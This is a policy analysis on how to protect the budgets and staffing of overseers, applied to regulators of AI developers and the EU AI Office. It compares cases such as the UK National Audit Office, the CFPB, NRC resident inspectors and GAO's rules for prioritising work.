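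In other respects, the older cases are too pessimistic a guide to AI oversight. An inspector in the Gulf spent much of the day in a helicopter and could watch only the work that the crew chose to do while he was there. An evaluator with access to a developer's systems can read months of records from a desk and use software to search them. The offshore board wanted inspectors to study live data from rigs for the same reason. With good access, an overseer of AI developers may therefore need fewer hours per case than the physical inspectorates did, though the problems with automated searches in the Hugging Face inquiry make this saving far from certain.

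AI evaluators have no settled standards and no agreed way to report unfinished work, so a shortage of hours may not show in their reports. A council auditor who runs out of time, by contrast, can say exactly which balances remain unchecked, and must give a disclaimer that everyone in the trade understands. The English figures were humiliating for everyone involved, but they let the public see the problem growing for five years.

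## Rules that protect an overseer's budget and staff

The public could see England's audit backlog growing, but no rule required anyone to supply more auditors. The law protects some overseers better by keeping their budgets out of the control of the people they check, guaranteeing the overseers an income, or promising them enough staff. Other rules address workload, for example by requiring funding for each new duty. All these protections have weaknesses, and politicians have found ways around several.

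### Budgets that ministers don't set

The UK's National Audit Office (NAO) audits every government department, including the Treasury, which controls most public budgets. To keep the Treasury from controlling its own auditor, the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* requires the NAO and its head to estimate each year what resources they need. They submit the estimate to the Public Accounts Commission, a group of MPs, which reviews it, makes any changes it thinks appropriate and puts it before the House of Commons. The commission must consider the Treasury's advice but doesn't have to follow it.

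For 2026/27, the National Audit Office (2026) asked for £112.9 million on top of the £40.3 million it expected to earn, mostly from audit fees. Its plan assumed 1,122 full-time equivalent staff. The Public Accounts Committee, whose MPs use the office's findings to question officials, also advises on its budget. In *National Audit Office proposed Main Estimate 2026–27* (2026), the committee called the spending plans appropriate.

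INTOSAI, the international association of national audit offices, recommends this kind of protection in every country. In Principle 8 of its *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007), it calls for financial autonomy and appropriate resources and states that "the Executive should not control or direct the access to these resources."

Few countries meet that standard. The OECD's *Safeguarding the independence of supreme audit institutions* cites a 2023 survey of 166 national audit offices. Only 20% sent their budgets directly to the legislature, while 74% had to go through the finance ministry. About 44% reported interference in the budget process, such as cuts or late payments. These are self-reports, and some offices may have counted an ordinary cut as interference.

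The British system stops ministers from cutting the NAO's budget, but MPs can still cut it. In late 2010, the commission approved the NAO's own plan to save 21% in real terms over three years, according to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2011). One MP asked whether this was wise, since the NAO saved the public about 11 times what it cost. By March 2015, the cut since 2010/11 was due to exceed 25% after inflation, according to Parallel Parliament's *National Audit Office*. Even then, the chair of the Public Accounts Committee told NAO officials that she thought they were "a back-office function" and complained that they weren't saving as much on administration as government departments were.

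The NAO probably proposed the cuts itself because an auditor of government waste could hardly ask for an exemption from austerity. Its budget has since recovered, but the NAO plans another real-terms cut of 5.7% between 2025/26 and 2028/29.

Australia gives its parliament less control. A parliamentary committee reviews the national audit office's draft budget but can only make recommendations. The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit's *Public Accounts and Audit Joint Committee* (2026) reports that the audit office had lost an average of about A$5 million a year for five years. The government also automatically cuts its agencies' funding each year through an "efficiency dividend". Without it, the audit office's basic funding would now be A$10.3 million higher.

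Principle 8 applies only loosely to AI overseers. National auditors need protection from ministers because they audit ministers' departments, whereas AI overseers check companies. But governments also buy AI products and want their own country's developers to succeed. The White House has already stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. A parliamentary commission would make it harder for ministers to punish an overseer through its budget, but it couldn't prevent them from ordering an overseer not to publish.

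### Income outside the annual budget

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) supervises banks, lenders and debt collectors. Congress wanted to keep its funding out of the annual appropriations process, so the bureau's director decides how much money it reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve must provide that amount, up to a limit. In May 2024, the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that this arrangement was constitutional.

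The protection failed in July 2025, when Congress lowered the limit from 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, to 6.5%. The maximum the bureau could draw fell by 46%, but Congress didn't reduce the bureau's duties to match.

The bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, then stopped asking for money. The law provides for transfers from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". In November 2025, Justice Department lawyers decided that this meant profits after interest costs, and the Federal Reserve was making a loss by that measure. Three federal judges have rejected this reading, according to National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*. The latest to do so, in September 2026, held that the director has a duty to request the money. Hill (2026), in *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*,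 describes the refusal to ask as a "now-suspended" policy.

The court victories have kept the bureau open but have not restored its work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in a December 2026 report, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, that the bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. The bureau has started one new enforcement case under its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. It told GAO that it wanted to reduce regulatory burden and stay within its legal authority.

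The US consumer watchdog resumed examinations in the spring of 2026, but more than half used an "expedited review", which finds minor lapses at most, according to *US consumer watchdog examiners adopt lighter touch amid pressure and threats* (Gillison, 2026). Gillison's sources say such reviews used to be rare.

The bureau's staff also fell from 1,748 in January 2025 to 1,069 in July 2026, according to GAO figures quoted in Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*. Those who left retired or went voluntarily. The administration wants to reduce the staff further, to 556, through layoffs. In June 2026, an appeals court upheld an injunction against those layoffs, according to *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, 2026). A lower court must review the plan before it can go ahead, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Sends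 CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*.

The bureau's funding rule protected it from Congress's annual vote but gave great power to the director, whom the president can dismiss at will. A better rule for an AI overseer would transfer last year's amount, adjusted for inflation, unless the overseer justified a different figure. The money would then arrive even if the director didn't want it, though no funding rule can make a hostile director spend it on examinations.

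### A minimum number of inspectors

A law or policy can protect on-site staffing by requiring a minimum number of inspectors at each site. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, so it needs at least 110 for its roughly 55 sites. The inspectors have offices at the plant and can walk around it freely. They normally move on after no more than seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

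The body that sets a staffing minimum can also relax it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission once aimed to have one more inspector than reactors at each site, so a plant with two reactors would have three inspectors. It relaxed that policy in the late 1990s.

Inspectors who work on site can still miss a problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin inner lining held back the pressurized water. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant while the damage developed.

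Large banks have much bigger resident teams. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase had about 65 examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, its main federal bank regulator, and about 40 from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. That year, a unit of the bank in London lost more than $6 billion on complex bets. A Senate investigation found that the bank had omitted important information about the unit from its routine reports, and that the Comptroller's examiners had been slow to notice.

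JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees at the time, or one examiner for every 2,500. METR's six people at Anthropic amount to one for every 880 employees, a higher ratio. Headcount is a poor basis for comparing the two, because many of the bank's employees worked in branches that posed little risk to the financial system, while much of Anthropic's work goes into building the models METR is there to assess. A staffing minimum for overseers of AI developers should therefore depend on the work to be checked rather than on the developer's number of employees.

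Two inspectors at each of five AI developers would be a modest start. If each inspector worked 1,400 hours a year, every developer would get 2,800 hours of attention annually, as much as in Apollo Research's four-month pilot at OpenAI. But if inspectors stayed four years and each vacancy took six months to fill, each post would be empty 11% of the time, and at least one of a developer's two posts would be empty about 21% of the time. The overseer would need 11 or 12 posts to keep an average of ten inspectors at work.

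### A legal promise of adequate resources

European law often requires that regulators have enough resources. Article 52(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires each EU country to give its data protection authority the staff, money, technology and premises it needs to work effectively. Article 70 of the AI Act sets a similar requirement for the national authorities that enforce that law. These authorities must also have enough permanently available staff who understand AI, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, among other subjects.

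Despite the GDPR promise, more than three-quarters of data protection authorities said they had too few people in a 2022 survey by the European Data Protection Board, which brings the authorities together. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights heard similar concerns in interviews published in 2024. Regulators have a reason to ask for more staff, and many had already gained some since the GDPR took effect in 2018. But they had also received many more complaints and new duties under other digital laws.

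The promise is hard to enforce because the law doesn't define "adequate" or "necessary". The European Commission can sue a government for breaking it, but a judge has no obvious way to decide whether an authority with 80 people needs 90 or 150. The law would be easier to enforce if it required a result, such as enough staff to finish 90% of complaints within a year. But a government could meet that target by shortening investigations, so someone would also have to check their quality.

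Article 70 does at least require governments to report every two years on their authorities' resources and whether those resources are adequate. These reports could embarrass a government that has done little, but the slow start in naming national contact points suggests that some governments would accept the embarrassment rather than act.

### Money for each new duty

An overseer may need a year to hire people for a new duty that legislators can approve in an afternoon. Under a funding rule, legislators would need an estimate of the staff hours before voting on the duty, and would then have to provide the money to pay for them.

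The UK National Audit Office's (NAO) 2026/27 plan lists the audits it expects to gain, including train companies, a state energy company and a housing bank. It gives the rough size of each audit and whether the audited body or Parliament will pay. The fees cover the regular work but not the cost of learning how a new organization operates, so the NAO asked Parliament for a further £1.2 million for one-off costs. It keeps no contingency money, but it can ask for more during the year if Parliament or the government gives it extra work.

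This practice hasn't always been followed. In 2016, the NAO was about to begin examining whether the Bank of England spent its money well. The Public Accounts Committee's *National Audit Office 2016-17 estimate* records an NAO official telling MPs that the NAO had assumed it could do this within its existing budget. That may have been reasonable for one more piece of work, but an overseer that makes the same assumption every year will eventually have too many duties for its staff, even if each one seemed small when it was added.

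A yearly project inside each of ten developers would add 28,000 hours of work a year for the hypothetical AI regulator described earlier. That would require 20 more full-time staff, which would cost $4 million a year at $200,000 each. If hiring took six months and training took three, the regulator would need the money in January for a duty that began in October. Legislators could also delay the duty until the regulator had filled a set share of the posts. But a government that disliked the duty could then block it by not hiring anyone, so the law should set a date by which the duty begins regardless of staffing.

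A rule about new duties doesn't help an overseer when its existing duties grow. Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office, which estimates the cost of politicians' proposals, received 40% more requests in the first six months of the current parliament than in the same period of the last one. Its average turnaround time has risen from 15 days to 24. The office wants to add ten people to its permanent staff of 44.

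One way to protect an overseer's budget is to tie it to a measure of its workload. Australia's audit office has proposed that its funding for performance audits grow in line with government spending, which has risen more than twice as fast over the past decade. The committee that reviews the office's budget supports the idea. For an AI overseer, the number of incidents or major training runs would be a better measure, as long as the overseer couldn't increase its budget by counting minor incidents.

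A reserve can cover a surge in work while legislators decide how to respond. Australia's budget office has a special fund meant to hold A$6 million, but the fund now needs a top-up of just over A$4 million. The office also runs operating losses, and says a core reason is election work for which its funding hasn't risen since 2012. A reserve works best for rare surges, and an overseer that uses one to pay for ordinary work may have nothing left when a large incident happens.

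### Ranking, declining and dropping work

GAO, Congress's auditor, has clear rules for a workload it can't fully control. In recent years, it has had about 3,500 staff and received roughly 600 new legal mandates and congressional requests a year. That is nearly six people for each, including managers and support staff.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) gives first priority to work required by law or another formal congressional mandate. Requests from congressional leaders and committee heads, including senior members of the minority party, come next. Requests from individual members come last, and GAO often has no staff left for them. Because Congress knows this order, GAO can decline a request without seeming to take sides.

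But these rules rank work by who asked for it. A minor study that a senator inserted into a law takes priority over an urgent question from an ordinary member. An AI overseer should instead rank its work by risk and supplement this with the random checks described earlier.

GAO also asks Congress to repeal duties that have become outdated. The GAO Mandates Revision Act of 2016 ended or changed several of the agency's recurring reports. An AI law would probably need such changes more often, because a test that is useful for one generation of models may be pointless for the next. Requirements could expire after three years unless legislators renewed them. Developers would lobby against renewing the ones they disliked, so the overseer should publish its own view of which are still useful.

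Good rules for ranking work don't protect the budget that pays for it. In the summer of 2025, after the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Trump administration had illegally withheld money approved by Congress, House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget from about $812 million to $415 million. The final law, passed that November, kept it at about $812 million. Under the House figure, GAO would still have had to do the work required by law, so most of the cuts would have fallen on work requested by committees.

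Overseers should also report the work they leave undone. The NAO publishes the share of audited bodies that release their accounts before Parliament's summer break, which rose from 55% in 2024 to 64% in 2025. An AI overseer could report how many incidents it didn't investigate, how many planned tests it dropped and how many hours they would have taken. It should withhold recent details about individual companies, since a developer that knew nobody was checking its training runs might take more risks.

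### Matching the rules to the threats

| Rule | Threat it meets best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Budget set by a parliamentary commission | Annual cuts by ministers | MPs can make the cuts themselves |
| Income outside the annual budget | Annual cuts by legislators | Legislators can lower the limit, and a hostile director can refuse the money |
| Minimum number of inspectors, with rotation | Loss of staff and, to some extent, industry influence | Posts can stand empty, and inspectors can miss what matters |
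| Legal promise of adequate resources | Annual cuts | Courts can't easily measure "adequate" |
| Money for each new duty | Growing duties | Old duties can grow too |
| Power to rank or decline work | Growing duties | Dangerous cases may go unexamined |
| Repeal of outdated duties | Growing duties | Industry may lobby to end useful duties |
| Public reporting of unfinished work | Growing duties and loss of staff | Legislators can ignore the report |

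Most of these rules do little about industry influence. A company that can't cut an overseer's budget directly can still lobby the legislators who set it, as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could. Rotating inspectors helps, as do the waiting periods and pooled payments described earlier. Public hearings by a parliamentary commission would also make it easier to see which politicians wanted to cut the budget.

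An overseer needs several of these rules because each covers a different threat. The CFPB had an unusually secure income but no minimum number of examiners. GAO has a good system for choosing its work but depends on an annual vote for its money. If a legislature could adopt only two rules for an AI overseer, the best choice would be to require money for each new duty and public reporting of unfinished work. Both rules are cheap, and they would make it harder for legislators to claim later that they hadn't known about a shortage.

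### The case for letting politicians cut

Most rules that protect an overseer's budget or staff take a decision away from officials whom voters can remove. Public money is limited, so a legislature that shields an AI overseer from cuts may have to cut schools or courts more deeply. Overseers also have their own interests, and they can exaggerate dangers, spend years on trivial cases and delay useful products. Legislators rarely have the expertise to correct individual decisions, so controlling the budget may be their only practical way to restrain an agency.

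Voters may also want less regulation. In 2024, Americans elected a president and a Congress that favored it. If the CFPB had carried on as before, its opponents could fairly have asked what the election had changed. Justice Samuel Alito made a related objection in his dissent from the Supreme Court's ruling that year, arguing that the bureau could finance its own agenda without control by Congress.

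The objection is even stronger for AI, because nobody yet knows how many overseers are needed. Published estimates range from a few dozen people to well over a thousand. A law that guaranteed 500 posts today might protect 400 people doing unnecessary tests, or fix the number far too low.

An overseer's duties, like its budget, are a democratic decision. When legislators require someone to inspect AI developers and officials then withhold the money, the officials in effect repeal the law without a vote. The judge in the September 2026 CFPB case held that the director's refusal to request money violated the separation of powers, according to Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026). Legislators who want less oversight can still reduce the duties openly and cut the budget to match.

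This reply is a good argument against Vought's refusal but a weaker one against the lower funding cap that Congress passed in 2025. Elected legislators voted for that cap, and a later Congress can raise it. Critics can fairly object that Congress cut the money without saying which duties the bureau should drop. A rule requiring Congress to name those duties whenever it cuts the bureau's funding would leave the choice with legislators and make it visible.

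The NAO also shows that a body can be independent of ministers and still answer to elected politicians. MPs can change its budget, and outside auditors check whether it spends its own money well. An AI overseer could have a five-year budget that expired unless the legislature renewed it, with an independent review of its work before each vote. This would still constrain a government elected in the second year. Some delay is necessary if an overseer is to hire people for longer than a year, and the legislature could still make an urgent change by passing an ordinary law.

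Fixed minimums are harder to defend on democratic grounds, since they protect posts whether or not the work still needs doing. They should be low, like the NRC's two inspectors per site, and the overseer should have to justify anything above them.

### What protects the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has much more protection against excessive work than against a shortage of money or staff.

| Rule | Does the AI Office have it? |
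|---|---|
| Budget set outside the executive | No. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive |
| Income outside the annual budget | No. It depends on the general EU budget |
| Minimum number of inspectors | No |
| Legal promise of adequate resources | No. Article 70 covers national authorities |
| Money for each new duty | Partly. The Commission estimates the cost of its proposals, but the staff can arrive late |
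| Power to rank or decline work | Yes, for most investigations, but it must receive incident reports and complaints |
| Repeal of outdated duties | Partly. The Commission must review the AI Act regularly, but duties don't expire |
| Public reporting of unfinished work | No specific duty under the AI Act |

The power to choose investigations lets the office respond to a surge by postponing less urgent cases. It also makes a shortage easy to hide, as with voluntary evaluators.

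A cost estimate doesn't guarantee that an overseer will have enough staff in time. For the Digital Omnibus, the Commission had an estimate of the staff needed for the extra work, but it seems to have planned fewer posts than estimated and let some of the duties start before the staff arrived.

The office's place inside the Commission creates another risk, because the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, whose president objects to European technology laws. The Commission could ease a trade dispute by leaving the office's vacancies unfilled, without amending the AI Act. The European Parliament and national governments approve the EU budget and could demand more money for AI oversight, but they don't manage the office's staff from day to day.

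The AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and whether it needs more resources. That deadline is late, because the EU's next seven-year spending plan is due to begin in January 2028. Parliament could ask for the same assessment in 2027, in time to influence the plan.

The Commission could also start reporting unfinished work now, without a new law. Each year, it could publish the number of people in the two enforcement units, the posts still vacant, the incident reports nobody has analysed and the evaluations the office has postponed for lack of staff. A report for August 2026 would have shown 71 people at work and about 40 promised posts that weren't due until the following year.
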